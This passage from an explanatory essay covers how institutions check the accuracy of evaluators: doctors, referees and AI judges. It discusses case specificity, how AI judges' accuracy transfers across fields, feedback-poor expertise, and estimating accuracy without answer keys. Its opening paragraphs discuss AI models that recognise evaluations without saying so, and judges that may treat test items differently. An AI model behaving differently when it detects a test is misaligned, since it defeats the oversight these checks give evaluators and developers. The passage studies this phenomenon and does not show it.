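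The AI judges in this research need validating too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one of the researchers checked an AI judge's verdicts on 50 samples of a model's written reasoning and agreed with 47. All three disagreements were among the 35 samples the judge had marked as showing awareness of being tested. The researcher confirmed all 15 negative verdicts, but with so few samples, the judge could still be missing awareness in up to about 22% of those it marks as unaware. Verdicts of this kind are also based only on what the model writes, so a model that recognises a test without mentioning it would count as unaware.

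In these studies, AI judges look for evaluation awareness in other models. Whether the judges themselves recognise gold items and mark them differently seems to be an open question. This would be hard to measure from their reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that ordinary reasoning about assessing an answer can look like evaluation awareness, and most of an AI judge's reasoning is of that kind.

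A tester could give the judge the same labelled cases twice, once in the format of its ordinary work and once with the marks of a benchmark, such as a question number and a list of options, and compare the verdicts without examining the judge's reasoning. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, those marks make little difference to that judge. If they change, she should trust the figures from the ordinary format and hide labelled cases in the judge's daily work as carefully as Houston hides its fake cases.

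## Whether accuracy in one task or field predicts accuracy in another

A tester who hides labelled cases in an evaluator's daily work learns how accurate the evaluator is on cases of that kind. Institutions often also want to know how accurate the evaluator will be on other kinds. An editor may have tested a referee on number theory and now need a geometry paper reviewed, or an AI developer may have validated a judge on mathematics and want it to mark essays. Medical educators have studied this problem the longest, and they found that skill carries over from one case to another much less than they had expected.

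### Case specificity in medicine

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University looked for a general method of clinical reasoning by watching experienced doctors and students diagnose standardised patients, people trained to present a set illness. According to Geoffrey Norman's *Research in clinical reasoning* (2005), everyone from novice to expert formed a few hypotheses within minutes and gathered information to test them, but experts had better hypotheses. Success on one problem poorly predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein, who published the Michigan work with Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka in 1978, called this content specificity, though most researchers now call it *case specificity*.

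If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 means that a doctor who does better than another on one problem has a 53% to 60% chance of doing better on the next. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* makes the stronger claim that performance on one case did not predict performance on another, which is nearly right for practical purposes.

Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, conclude that diagnostic accuracy depends less on a doctor's strategy than on mastery of the content. Experienced doctors seem to recognise familiar cases directly and to test hypotheses only when a case is difficult. Norman compares them to chess masters, who are estimated to remember 50,000 positions. A doctor's examples come from the patients she happens to see, so they probably cover some conditions better than others.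 That would support editors' habit of matching referees to a paper's topic, and would make a credential in the right specialty more informative than a high score on a general test.

Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, notes that doctors perform inconsistently even on different problems with the same diagnosis, so gaps in knowledge of particular diseases cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

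### Patchy knowledge or noisy measurement

Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, and each case was followed by questions about what to ask, diagnose or do. About 80% of the error variance came from students doing well on one question and badly on another within the same case. The variance tied to particular questions was more than five times the variance tied to particular cases (0.1106 compared with 0.0195). Students who knew some topics and not others would be expected to do well or badly on a case as a whole, so gaps in topic knowledge do not explain most of this variance.

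This attributes the inconsistency to the question rather than the case, but does not explain it. Each student presumably answered each question once, so the 0.1106 combines real gaps in knowledge with lucky guesses and misread wording.

Kreiter and Bergus (2007) suggest in *Case Specificity* that much of the variation in clinicians' performance from case to case may be measurement error. Measurements of clinical skill agree much less than repeated measurements of a thumb with a ruler, because examiners are scoring something vaguer with checklists that only partly describe it. Psychologists may therefore have based theories of reasoning partly on measurement error.

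Suppose doctors' scores on two cases correlate at 0.2, and each score has a reliability of 0.4 as a measure of how well a doctor would do on that case if she could see it again with no memory of it. The true correlation is then 0.2 / √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.5, because luck in the scores hides most of the relationship. If the reliability were 0.8, the true correlation would be only 0.25.

Scores based on more than one case should depend less on luck. In *Clinical competence*, Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007) compared medical students' final scores in ten clerkships, which are hospital placements in different specialties. The correlations were still low to moderate, which suggests that ability does depend partly on the specialty. The researchers also found that knowledge of each specialty could not fully explain the scores, and that students needed a general ability as well. So a student who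 is good in one specialty is somewhat more likely than average to be good in another.

### How many cases a test needs

A hospital does not have to settle this dispute to design a test, because either explanation means that one case is too few. Let *r* be the correlation between any two cases, which is also the reliability of a single case, and let every case score have a variance of 1. When the tester adds up *n* cases, the part of the total that reflects shared ability has variance *n*²*r*, because it accumulates in step. The part peculiar to each case has variance *n*(1 − *r*), because it partly cancels out. The reliability of the total is the first part's share of the whole:

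*R* = *n*²*r* / (*n*²*r* + *n*(1 − *r*)) = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. With *r* = 0.2 and sixteen cases,

*R* = 16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8

van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, say that examiners often treat 0.80 as the minimum acceptable reliability, with a higher bar for licensing. To reach it, a tester would need 36 cases if the correlation were 0.1 and ten if it were 0.3.

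Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth collected reliability estimates for several kinds of examination used to assess clinical trainees, and concluded that wide sampling of content matters more than standardisation. Short written cases had a reliability of 0.32 after one hour of testing and 0.79 after eight. An hour of standardised stations with simulated patients had a reliability of 0.54. Oral examinations about real patients whom the examiner had watched the trainee see reached 0.73 in an hour, although they were much less standardised. Every method needed at least two hours to pass 0.80, and most needed four or more. Each estimate comes from a single study, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

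A reliability of 0.8 applies only to cases from the same pool as the test. The table shows what happens when an editor needs a referee for geometry but has mostly number theory manuscripts with known answers. It uses invented correlations between a referee's results on two manuscripts, 0.2 within a field and 0.1 across the two fields.

| Manuscripts in the test | Correlation with true skill in geometry | Chance that the higher scorer of two referees is better at geometry |
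|---|---|---|
| 16 in number theory | 0.45 | 65% |
| 100 in number theory | 0.49 | 66% |
| 8 in number theory, 8 in geometry | 0.75 | 77% |
| 16 in geometry | 0.89 | 85% |

Adding 84 number theory manuscripts barely helps, because the correlation cannot exceed 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Replacing eight of the original sixteen with geometry manuscripts helps far more. The editor cannot work out the 0.5 limit from any number of number theory scores, so she would have to test some referees in both fields.

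### AI judges in different subjects

An AI judge can mark a thousand items cheaply, so testers can remove nearly all the luck from its scores. There is still a limit to how well those scores can predict its accuracy in another task or field. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the scores of two small judges with human ratings in five categories.

| Category | LLaMA-3-8B, correlation with people | Qwen2.5-7B, correlation with people |
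|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A team that validated both judges on factual questions would choose Qwen, and so have the worse judge for instruction following. A good result on facts was also almost no guide to performance on writing, where neither judge was much use. Both models date from 2024. Stronger judges would probably do better in every category, but they might not rank in the same order in each.

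*SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small language models as judges on eight benchmarks in three domains. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, matched the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time. The gap between a judge's accuracy on mathematics and on general questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 40% depending on the model family, and explained most of the spread between judges. Two judges with equal scores in mathematics could therefore differ greatly on general questions.

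The best way to run a judge also changed with the subject. In mathematics, eight of 13 judges did better when they had to answer almost immediately than when they could write out long reasoning, gaining 2% to 7% on individual datasets. In other subjects, the same judge could do better with long reasoning. A team that chooses quick verdicts based on a mathematics test may therefore get worse results in other subjects.

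In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared pairs of conversations about documents in machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair contained a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a violated instruction. A judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw. The ranking of the judges held up when the researchers used only some of the results, relaxed the rule for credit or calculated the ratings by another method. These checks did not vary the subject, so they do not establish that the best judge in finance is also the best in biomedicine.

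The order might still be similar in all three fields, because the format and the seven types of flaw stayed the same and only the subject matter changed. The strongest and weakest judges were also nearly 1,200 points apart on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. On the usual version of that scale, the strongest judge's odds of getting an item right would be about a thousand times the weakest's. With a range that wide, the overall order can hold even if judges with similar ratings swap places, and a team usually has to choose between judges with similar ratings.

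In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 LLM judges whether users' requests were safe under a written policy. One set of 194 requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. When the researchers explained the new terms, the judges' average F-measure rose by 0.06, and weaker judges such as Llama 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which shows that some of the stronger models' lead had come from knowing the vocabulary.

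The judges responded much less when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions, and mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. A company that validates a judge on its own policy therefore can't assume that the judge will apply another company's policy equally well. The best judge in one language or safety task was not always the best in another.

### From checkable questions to matters of taste

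Known answers are easiest to find for factual and mathematical questions, so testers would like accuracy on those to predict accuracy on open-ended work. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) comes close to testing this, because it had the same five AI judges and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture on different scales. On task quality, the easiest scale to check, the judges agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with each other (0.418 compared with 0.474). On two subjective scales, the figures were 58% and 66%. Since each figure is relative to the agreement between people, the drop is not simply due to people disagreeing more about matters of taste.

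AI judges can do even worse on creative work. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how AI judges and human panels ranked models by their marketing ideas. The correlation was typically 0.35 or less, and switching AI judges often changed the ranking.

LLM judges can agree closely with experts on some tasks in a field and much less on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.48 when it rated the safety of counselling replies, yet assessment of psychosocial safety was also among the tasks with the highest correlations. A hospital could not have predicted how well a judge would agree with experts from knowing only that the task was in healthcare, or even that it concerned safety.

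Low correlations can also come from a poor test. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) used questions from Japan's national school assessment to compare GPT-4o's marks for several models' answers with marks given by two people. Across the models, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. The Japanese result is based on four questions, and people gave most models about the same low mark, so there was hardly any difference between models for GPT-4o to detect.

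A direct test would measure many judges' accuracy on both checkable tasks and open-ended work that experts had marked, then correlate the two. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Five judges would be too few, because any correlation below about 0.88 could be chance. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 reliably would take about 29 judges, and more if several came from the same family. The nearest evidence is the comparison by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, in which Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on human preferences and 20th on correctness. However, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on code, still found faults in answers about other subjects, so some of the skill carries over.

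### The same work with less evidence

A judge's accuracy can fail to carry over even when the subject, the rules and the work stay the same. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) studied AI judges that check the work of AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The judge reads a record of the steps and decides, for example, whether a step was correct or whether the agent behaved safely. In practice, a judge often sees a shortened record.

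The researchers took about 2,200 records, or pairs of records, from four benchmarks and shortened them in one of three ways: merging several operations into one named action, showing only the result a helper agent returned and not its work, or replacing earlier history with a marker. Seven models judged the full and shortened versions. The researchers then looked only at verdicts that had been right on the full record.

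| What the judge could no longer see | Correct verdicts that became wrong or disappeared |
|---|---|
| The operations inside a merged action | 31.0% |
| The work of a helper agent | 30.9% |
| Earlier history | 20.3% |

Missing evidence probably caused much of the loss, although some of the original verdicts must have been lucky guesses that could change on any second reading. When the researchers put the missing evidence back, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and changed only 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived. They recovered fewer verdicts when they judged the shortened record again.

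A judge's instructions affected how it failed. Judges asked for a direct verdict mostly failed by giving a wrong one, while those told to identify their evidence first more often gave no usable verdict. On one benchmark of whether individual steps were correct, merging actions made Gemini 3.7 Flash lose 18.3% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly and 33.2% when it had to cite evidence. Requiring evidence did worse by that measure, but an editor would rather hear that a referee cannot tell from a proof sketch than receive a confident wrong verdict. An editor who plans to send referees sketches should also test them on sketches.

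### Ranking against level

An evaluator's accuracy in one field could predict accuracy in another in two ways. The better of two evaluators might remain the better one, or someone who is right 90% of the time might stay right 90% of the time. Knowing which of two referees is more accurate is enough to choose between them, but not to decide how far to trust a verdict.

Researchers can easily mistake correlation for agreement, because a correlation measures only ranking and relative distances. A judge that gave every essay two points too many would correlate perfectly with the experts. Han and Zhou (2025), who tested 54 models as judges in *Judge's Verdict*, therefore argue that testers should measure actual agreement as well as correlation.

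*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) tested whether one system could rank people's work correctly in a new field and also score it accurately. The study used 195 simulated conversations from one German university, in three sets: medical students advising a patient about a tick bite, medical students advising a parent about vaccination, and trainee teachers talking to parents. Experts had rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Four small AI judges scored the transcripts on qualities such as empathy and paraphrasing. The researchers trained a statistical model on two of the sets to predict the expert's rating from those scores and some measures of voice and facial expression, then tested it on the third.

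The predictions' rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.53 on the unseen set, compared with 0.42 when the researchers trained and tested the model within a single set. Training on other fields probably isn't better in itself, since it gave the model more conversations to learn from. When the model used only the AI judges' scores, the advantage shrank to 0.006 on identical test conversations. It is safer to conclude that the model did no worse in a new field. On the two medical sets, the model also matched the expert better than the simulated patients or the students did. However, all three sets came from the same university, and experts in all three looked for similar techniques, such as active listening.

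The level of the predicted ratings was much less accurate. Predictions averaged 3.28 for conversations the expert rated 2 and 3.94 for those the expert rated 5. The average error was 0.70 points, compared with 0.82 for giving every conversation the average rating. Part of this compression would occur in any field, because a model with weak evidence does best by guessing near the middle. But the researchers also point out that a judge's 3 means something different in a medical consultation than in a talk with a parent. They recommend using the system to rank conversations and flag the worst, and recalibrating it before reporting ratings.

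For AI judges, there is little evidence on whether the better judge stays better when only the subject changes. When the kind of task changes, the order can reverse, as it did between factual questions and instruction following. Hallmen and André's system still ranked conversations in roughly the right order in a new field, but they did not test whether the better of two judges stays better. A judge's level of accuracy usually does not carry over, with gaps of up to 40% between mathematics and general questions. For people, a ranking based on a single case hardly carries over. A ranking based on a long and varied test carries over to some extent within medicine, but nobody has shown how far it does so beyond medicine. We can learn little from examinations about whether people's level of accuracy carries over, because examiners decide how hard each question is. A doctor who scores 70% in cardiology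 and 60% in neurology may have sat a harder neurology paper.

A tester can correct an accuracy estimate from another field by testing the judge on cases with known answers in the new field. If the judge marks 50 randomly chosen cases there and gets 40 right, its accuracy in that field is probably between 66% and 90%, whatever it scored elsewhere.

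## Why some fields can check their experts and others cannot

Finding 50 cases with known answers is easy in some fields and nearly impossible in others. A weather forecaster learns every evening whether it rained, but a journal referee may never learn whether a paper she approved was sound. Getting answers quickly lets an institution test its experts and also helps people become experts.

### Two conditions for trustworthy judgement

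*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, and they had expected to disagree. Larrick and Feiler name the same two requirements in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

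Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition. They see prices move every day, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

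The cues need not be perfect. A skilled poker player loses many hands and still wins over a year.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. An institution would do better to ask how regular the field is and what feedback the expert has had.

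### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* if it is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. The physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and his diagnoses always proved right because he was infecting the patients himself.

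Less dramatic cases of misleading experience are common. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases a person learns from with the cases she later has to judge. A personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have done. If the people she hires also get the best mentors, they will do well, and her test will look better than it is. More experience of the same kind may not correct either mistake, because the same cases will still be missing or distorted.

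A journal editor is in much the same position. She may hear about errors in papers she published, but she rarely finds out that a paper she rejected was right. Referees usually hear even less, which may be one reason their scores fell with experience at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*.

### Which professions have real experts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reviewed evidence on how well experienced people in different professions perform. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists.

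| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

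People in the first group mostly judge things that stay the same while they look at them, and they tend to get feedback. People in the second group mostly judge or predict what people will do. Some of the difference between the groups may come from how researchers measured success. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who admire experts usually compare them with their peers, while sceptics compare them with the best possible formula, which is a much harder standard.

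The lists are also too coarse for choosing an evaluator, because skill varies between tasks within a profession. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think nearly every profession is uneven in this way.

### Forecasting rain and forecasting politics

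Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. In 1984 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that meteorologists were well calibrated. A meteorologist can check her own calibration quickly. If she is well calibrated and has forecast a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it will rarely have rained on fewer than 61 or more than 79 of them. An analyst who forecasts political events ten years ahead has no results to check for a decade.

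The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from political and economic experts and compared them with what happened. After 15 years, these highly educated people had forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. This is good reason to ignore credentials when choosing a long-term political forecaster. Kahneman and Klein go further and conclude that the task is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Tetlock's result doesn't establish that, since someone without credentials might still do better than both groups.

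A simple formula often beats the expert where cues are weak but not useless. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 comparisons between formulas and clinicians, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the clinician was more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 experiment, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and the researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula nearly always did better than the clinician it was based on, because it gave the same answer to the same profile every time.

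### Doctors with more years in practice

Physicians appear on both sides of Shanteau's list, so experience should help them with some tasks and not others. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected research up to June 2004 on how doctors' performance changes with years in practice. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers the following 16 years, and its findings are nearly the opposite.

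| Doctors with more experience did | Research to June 2004 (62 evaluations) | June 2004 to 2020 (63 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| worse, on all or some measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| about the same | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| better, on all or some measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | not given |

Both reviews count results without weighing the size of each effect, and they cover different measures. In the earlier review, all 12 evaluations of doctors' knowledge found that those with more experience knew less. Many of the questions concerned recent findings, such as which drugs help after a heart attack. A doctor can hardly learn that from her own patients, because if a drug saves two patients in a hundred, she would need to treat thousands with and without it to notice.

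In the later review, the clearest benefit of experience was in safety, particularly in surgery. *Physician age and patient outcomes*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern. Some studies found more complications among younger surgeons' patients, while the limited evidence on non-surgical care suggested lower mortality with younger doctors. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since surgeons often see within hours or days that something has gone wrong, but operating is also a manual skill that improves with repetition.

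The evidence from patient deaths is less clear. The strongest study of patient outcomes in Choudhry's review, by Norcini and colleagues, covered 39,007 heart attack patients. Mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor's graduation, or about 10% higher after 20 years. The standard error of the yearly increase was 0.27%, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making* cites evidence that patients of first-year hospital doctors die more often than patients of doctors with over two years' experience, but also that patients of doctors under 40 die less often than patients of older doctors. Both can be true if doctors learn quickly at first and then fall behind.

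Years in practice are a poor measure of what doctors learn from experience. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that older doctors have treated more patients but may also have weaker memories, more distant training and out-of-date knowledge, and that researchers can seldom separate these effects. The number of patients a doctor treats may matter more than years in practice. MDLinx's *Are older doctors wiser?* reports that patient mortality rises from 10.8% for doctors under 40 to 12.1% for those 60 and over, but that treating many patients may offset the difference.

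### Where tests are easy and where credentials have to do

Feedback trains experts and also supplies answer keys. In feedback-rich fields, where practitioners learn soon and clearly whether they were right, an institution can easily build a known-answer test but has less need for one, because the experts are probably good. In feedback-poor fields, a test is more necessary but harder to build. The pattern has exceptions, because even unpredictable outcomes can supply an answer key once they are known.

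| | Outcomes known soon | Outcomes late, incomplete or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular cues** | Daily rain forecasts: experts become skilled, and a test is easy to build | Breast screening: skill is possible, but somebody has to collect the outcomes |
| **Weak cues** | Picking stocks: a test is easy to build and mostly finds luck | Long-term political forecasts: a test takes years and has found no advantage for experts |

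Known-answer tests are probably most valuable for work like picking stocks, because they can show an institution that the credentials it pays for do not predict performance.

Institutions rely most on credentials in fields where nobody learns how the experts' judgments turned out, because they have little else to go on. Credentials are also least trustworthy in those fields, since the people who trained and selected the experts had no feedback either. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* notes Shanteau's suggestion that people can pass for experts by looking the part, without a proven record. It also cites research in which expert auditors' assessments differed more from each other than those of less experienced auditors. Such experts are also a poor source of answers for known-answer tests.

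Radiologists can get much better feedback on one kind of error than on another. At the rates found in the American hospital that hid test mammograms in routine work, a radiologist who screened 1,000 women would recall about 200 healthy ones and miss one cancer. If her hospital passes on the results of follow-up examinations, she learns about the 200 false alarms within weeks. The missed cancer may come to light a year later, perhaps at another hospital, and she may never hear of it.

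A radiologist who reads screening mammograms has plenty of opportunity to learn which harmless shadows to ignore, but almost no opportunity to learn which dangerous ones she overlooks. A test set of old mammograms can teach her this if the screening programme then shows her which cancers she missed.

### Training AI on answers a program can check

AI developers have a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics, the program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, gives the simplest scoring rule of this kind, which is 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. Essays and advice have no correct answer to compare against, so developers usually score them with a reward model trained on people's preferences.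 According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), checkable rewards have driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, while models trained on open-ended writing without them tend to produce fluent but poor text.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on checkable problems also helps with open-ended requests. Every version started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and was trained on 5,000 prompts. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred each version's replies to those of a reference model.

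| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checked mathematics improved scores 45% as much as training on chat did on AlpacaEval, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement may be the untrained model learning to answer requests at all. More checkable material did not close the gap. A model trained elsewhere on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Chat training, without correct answers to check against, was nearly as good for mathematics as training on checked answers, except on the hardest competition problems.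 The reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on.

The open-ended scores are less reliable than the mathematical ones because they depend on an AI judge's preferences. The reward model was also trained on preferences, so the chat-trained model may have scored well partly because the reward model and the judge favor similar answers. Its lead on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8% for the model trained on checked mathematics), so those two factors don't explain it.

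Yin's experiment also measures how well a model answers questions, not how well it evaluates other people's answers, so it gives an editor little reason to expect a model trained on proofs to be a good referee in history.

A judge can stand in for the answer key in mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model that started at 72.2% on MATH500 reached 76.8% when a judge model scored its training answers and 76.9% when the answer key was used instead (95% interval for the judge-trained model relative to the other, 1.75 points worse to 1.50 better). Training on random scores brought it to 72.8%. This comparison could show that the judge was good enough only because mathematics has an answer key, so it can't be done for essays.

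*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check which option the model picked. Someone still has to decide which option is better, so the reward is only as reliable as that decision.

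## Estimating accuracy where no answer key exists

When nobody can yet tell which answer is right, a tester can still check whether evaluators agree with each other and whether each gives the same verdict when asked again. She can also wait to see which verdicts turn out right. Another option is to simulate the lack of an answer key by withholding known answers from people who couldn't find them alone. Turning any of these observations into an accuracy figure requires an assumption that she can't fully check.

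### Three evaluators and no answers

Suppose three referees judge the same large batch of manuscripts, half of them flawed, and each referee is as accurate on flawed manuscripts as on sound ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one referee's error on a manuscript makes another's no more likely. Two referees with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

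agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

The editor can observe the left side. One pair of referees gives her one equation with two unknowns, but three referees form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. Say that A and B agree on 74% of manuscripts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If *a*, *b* and *c* stand for twice each referee's accuracy minus 1, then

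*ab* = 0.48, *ac* = 0.32, *bc* = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.64, so *a* = 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%, so the editor has estimated all three accuracies without knowing the status of any manuscript.

The equations have a second solution, in which the referees are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same calculation to combine cheap labels, and rules out this solution by assuming that no source is worse than chance. The requirement that each referee be equally accurate on flawed and sound work matters more. Three referees who pass every manuscript agree 100% of the time, so the formula would put their accuracy at 100% even though they miss every flawed manuscript.

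*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating evaluators' accuracy without an answer key. Each evaluator has a separate error rate for each possible answer. The calculation can start by treating the majority verdict on every case as correct and working out each evaluator's error rates from those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to weight the votes and revise the verdicts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The method suits cases such as several anaesthetists rating the health of the same patients, an example in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

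Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, found that researchers can estimate the error rates of two tests without an answer key by applying both to two populations. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of sick people in each population. Each population supplies three independent figures (the shares positive on both tests, on the first only and on the second only), which makes six in total. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, the tests must work equally well in both, and their errors must be independent. An editor could try this with two referees and two batches of manuscripts, but if the flaws in one batch were subtler, the referees would do worse on it, violating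 the assumption that the tests work equally well in both populations.

In their basic form, all of these methods require the evaluators' errors to be independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that advisers who haven't communicated may come close to this. But advisers who have never met may still have learned the same mistaken rule, and so make the same errors.

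### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose referees A and B fall for the same trap in 20% of manuscripts and judge the rest independently, each with 87.5% accuracy, so each is right 70% of the time overall. Referee C trained elsewhere and is right on 90% of manuscripts, whether or not they contain the trap. A and B agree on 82.5% of manuscripts, while C agrees with each of them on 66%.

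| Referee | True accuracy | Accuracy from the agreement formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 70% |

An editor who trusted the formula would drop her best referee, and a larger batch of manuscripts would only make her surer.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found the same distortion in simulated medical data. Each simulated patient had results from four antibody tests, which tended to miss the same infected patients, and from an independent laboratory culture. An analysis that assumed independence underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. An infected patient whom all four antibody tests miss looks healthy, so a correct positive culture counts as a false alarm.

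Keddie's team also reanalysed results from 320 feverish patients in Thailand, some of whom had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated specificity of one antibody test was 87% in a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent, and 76% in a model that allowed the antibody tests to share errors in both infected and uninfected people. The second model fitted the data better, though the true figure is unknown. The team still prefers wrongly assuming independence to treating one imperfect test as perfect. In the simulations, the latter understated the antibody tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points.

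### How often language models err together

An AI developer can easily collect verdicts from ten models and apply agreement methods to them, but the models learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

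Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people per pair. If the errors of *k* judges correlate at ρ on average, their votes contain about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

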